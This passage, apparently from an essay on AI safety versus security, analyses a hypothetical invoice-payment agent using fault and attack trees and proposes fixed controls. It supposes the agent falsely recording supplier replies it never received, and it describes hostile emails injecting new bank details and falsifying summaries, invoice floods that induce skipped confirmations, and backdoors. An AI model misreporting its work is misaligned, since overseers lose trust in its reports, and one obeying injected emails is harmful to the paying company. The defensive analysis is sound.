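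Clear responsibility is another argument for separating safety from security. A security team that owns the mail server knows it has to patch it. If a joint committee owned every risk of the payment agent, an urgent patch might wait for a discussion of the agent's honesty. The distinction may also matter in court. Qi and colleagues note that, in the United States, a company that released a model without safeguards could be liable for the harm it caused. If the company had followed good practice and an attacker bypassed the safeguards, the attack might break the link between the company and the harm. A company that didn't document safety and security separately would find it harder to show which case applied.

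The strongest practical argument, at least for agents, is that many security measures work regardless of the model's intentions. A bank that refuses payments above a set amount will refuse them whether the agent has read a hostile email, has a backdoor or is cheating. The security team can build and test such a limit without understanding the model. Dang, in *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, describes a test in which the security company Cogent told five leading models to cheat. One fixed rule, applied whenever a model tried to use a tool, cut successful cheating by about 79%. The rule did not depend on persuading the models to behave, though Cogent has a commercial interest in the result.

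### The payment agent under layered separation

Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a year. The agent compares each invoice with the order, looks up the supplier's bank account in a register and prepares a payment. If an email gives new bank details, the agent must write to the contact in the register and wait for a reply before changing them. A clerk approves each payment after reading the agent's summary. All the figures in this example are invented.

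The security team protects the mailbox and the bank connection with strong logins, filters the mail, and screens the fine-tuning data. The safety team assumes that these measures work and tests the agent on past invoices. The agent prepares a wrong payment, such as a second payment for the same invoice, in 0.2% of cases, and the clerk catches 95% of these.

wrong payments = 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 1 a year

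The teams then exchange their results, as IEC TR 63069 recommends. The safety team explains that the worst outcome is a payment to a criminal's account, so the security team asks how someone could change a supplier's bank details and adds prompt injection to its list of threats. The security team cannot measure how easily an email misleads the agent, so it asks the safety team to find out. In a test with hostile emails, 1% succeed. Without this exchange, the estimate would have stayed at one wrong payment a year.

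The safety team also checks whether the agent misbehaves unprompted. It could use a test like *AM-Bench* (2026), in which an agent works through an office inbox and may come across a threat or an opportunity. After the tasks, the agent gets a message saying that its communications have been reviewed and the queue is closed, so the test continues past the agent's first good decision. Suppose the team finds that the agent, when it has a backlog, sometimes records a supplier's reply that it never received. Real suppliers rarely send wrong bank details, so the team rates this as a minor fault.

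### The payment agent under joint analysis

A joint team draws a combined fault and attack tree for money going to the wrong account. This happens only if the agent prepares a wrong payment and the clerk approves it.

The agent appears under both branches because it prepares the payment and writes the summary that the clerk relies on, so one hostile email could falsify both. The clerk's 95% came from ordinary mistakes with accurate summaries and does not apply here. If 200 hostile emails reach the agent each year and 1% succeed, the agent prepares two fraudulent payments a year.

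| Attack assumption | Accidental | Fraudulent | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk still catches 95% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The false summary deceives the clerk every time | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The joint team then asks who could benefit from the missing reply. An attacker could send hundreds of plausible invoices to create a backlog, wait until the agent starts skipping confirmations, and then send new bank details. None of these emails has to contain a hidden instruction, so the safety team's test with hostile emails would not reveal the problem, and the security team would see only a high volume of invoices that week.

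| Failure | Layered separation with a good exchange | Joint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the login for the bank connection | Found by the security team | Found |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Found by the safety team | Found |
| A hostile email changes the bank details | Found once the teams compare notes | Found |
| The same email falsifies the clerk's summary | Easily missed | Found, because the agent appears twice |
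| A flood of invoices makes the agent skip confirmations | Easily missed, because each half looks minor | Found, if the team asks who could cause the backlog |
| A backdoor responds to an unknown trigger | Probably missed | Probably missed |

The remedies are mostly simple. The clerk could see the original invoice and the register entry beside the summary. The bank could pay only accounts on a list the agent cannot edit, and an employee could phone the supplier before adding a new one. The list would stop a payment to a criminal's account whether the cause was a hostile email, a false confirmation or a backdoor. It would not stop the agent from paying a genuine supplier twice, so the clerk would still need to check payments.

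A good security team working alone might also have thought of the list, since companies have long used such controls against dishonest employees. The list would then have protected the company from the two missed failures even though nobody had identified them. The joint analysis would still have shown why the agent must not be able to edit the list and why the clerk should not depend on the agent's summaries.

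The joint analysis also goes out of date sooner. If the model's supplier releases a new version every few months, the 0.2% and the 1% have to be measured again each time, and the new version may skip confirmations in different circumstances. The list and the phone call need no new analysis as long as the agent's permissions stay the same. A company with little time could therefore set the fixed limits first and use the joint workshop for what the agent can still do within them, such as overpaying a real supplier or forwarding confidential emails.
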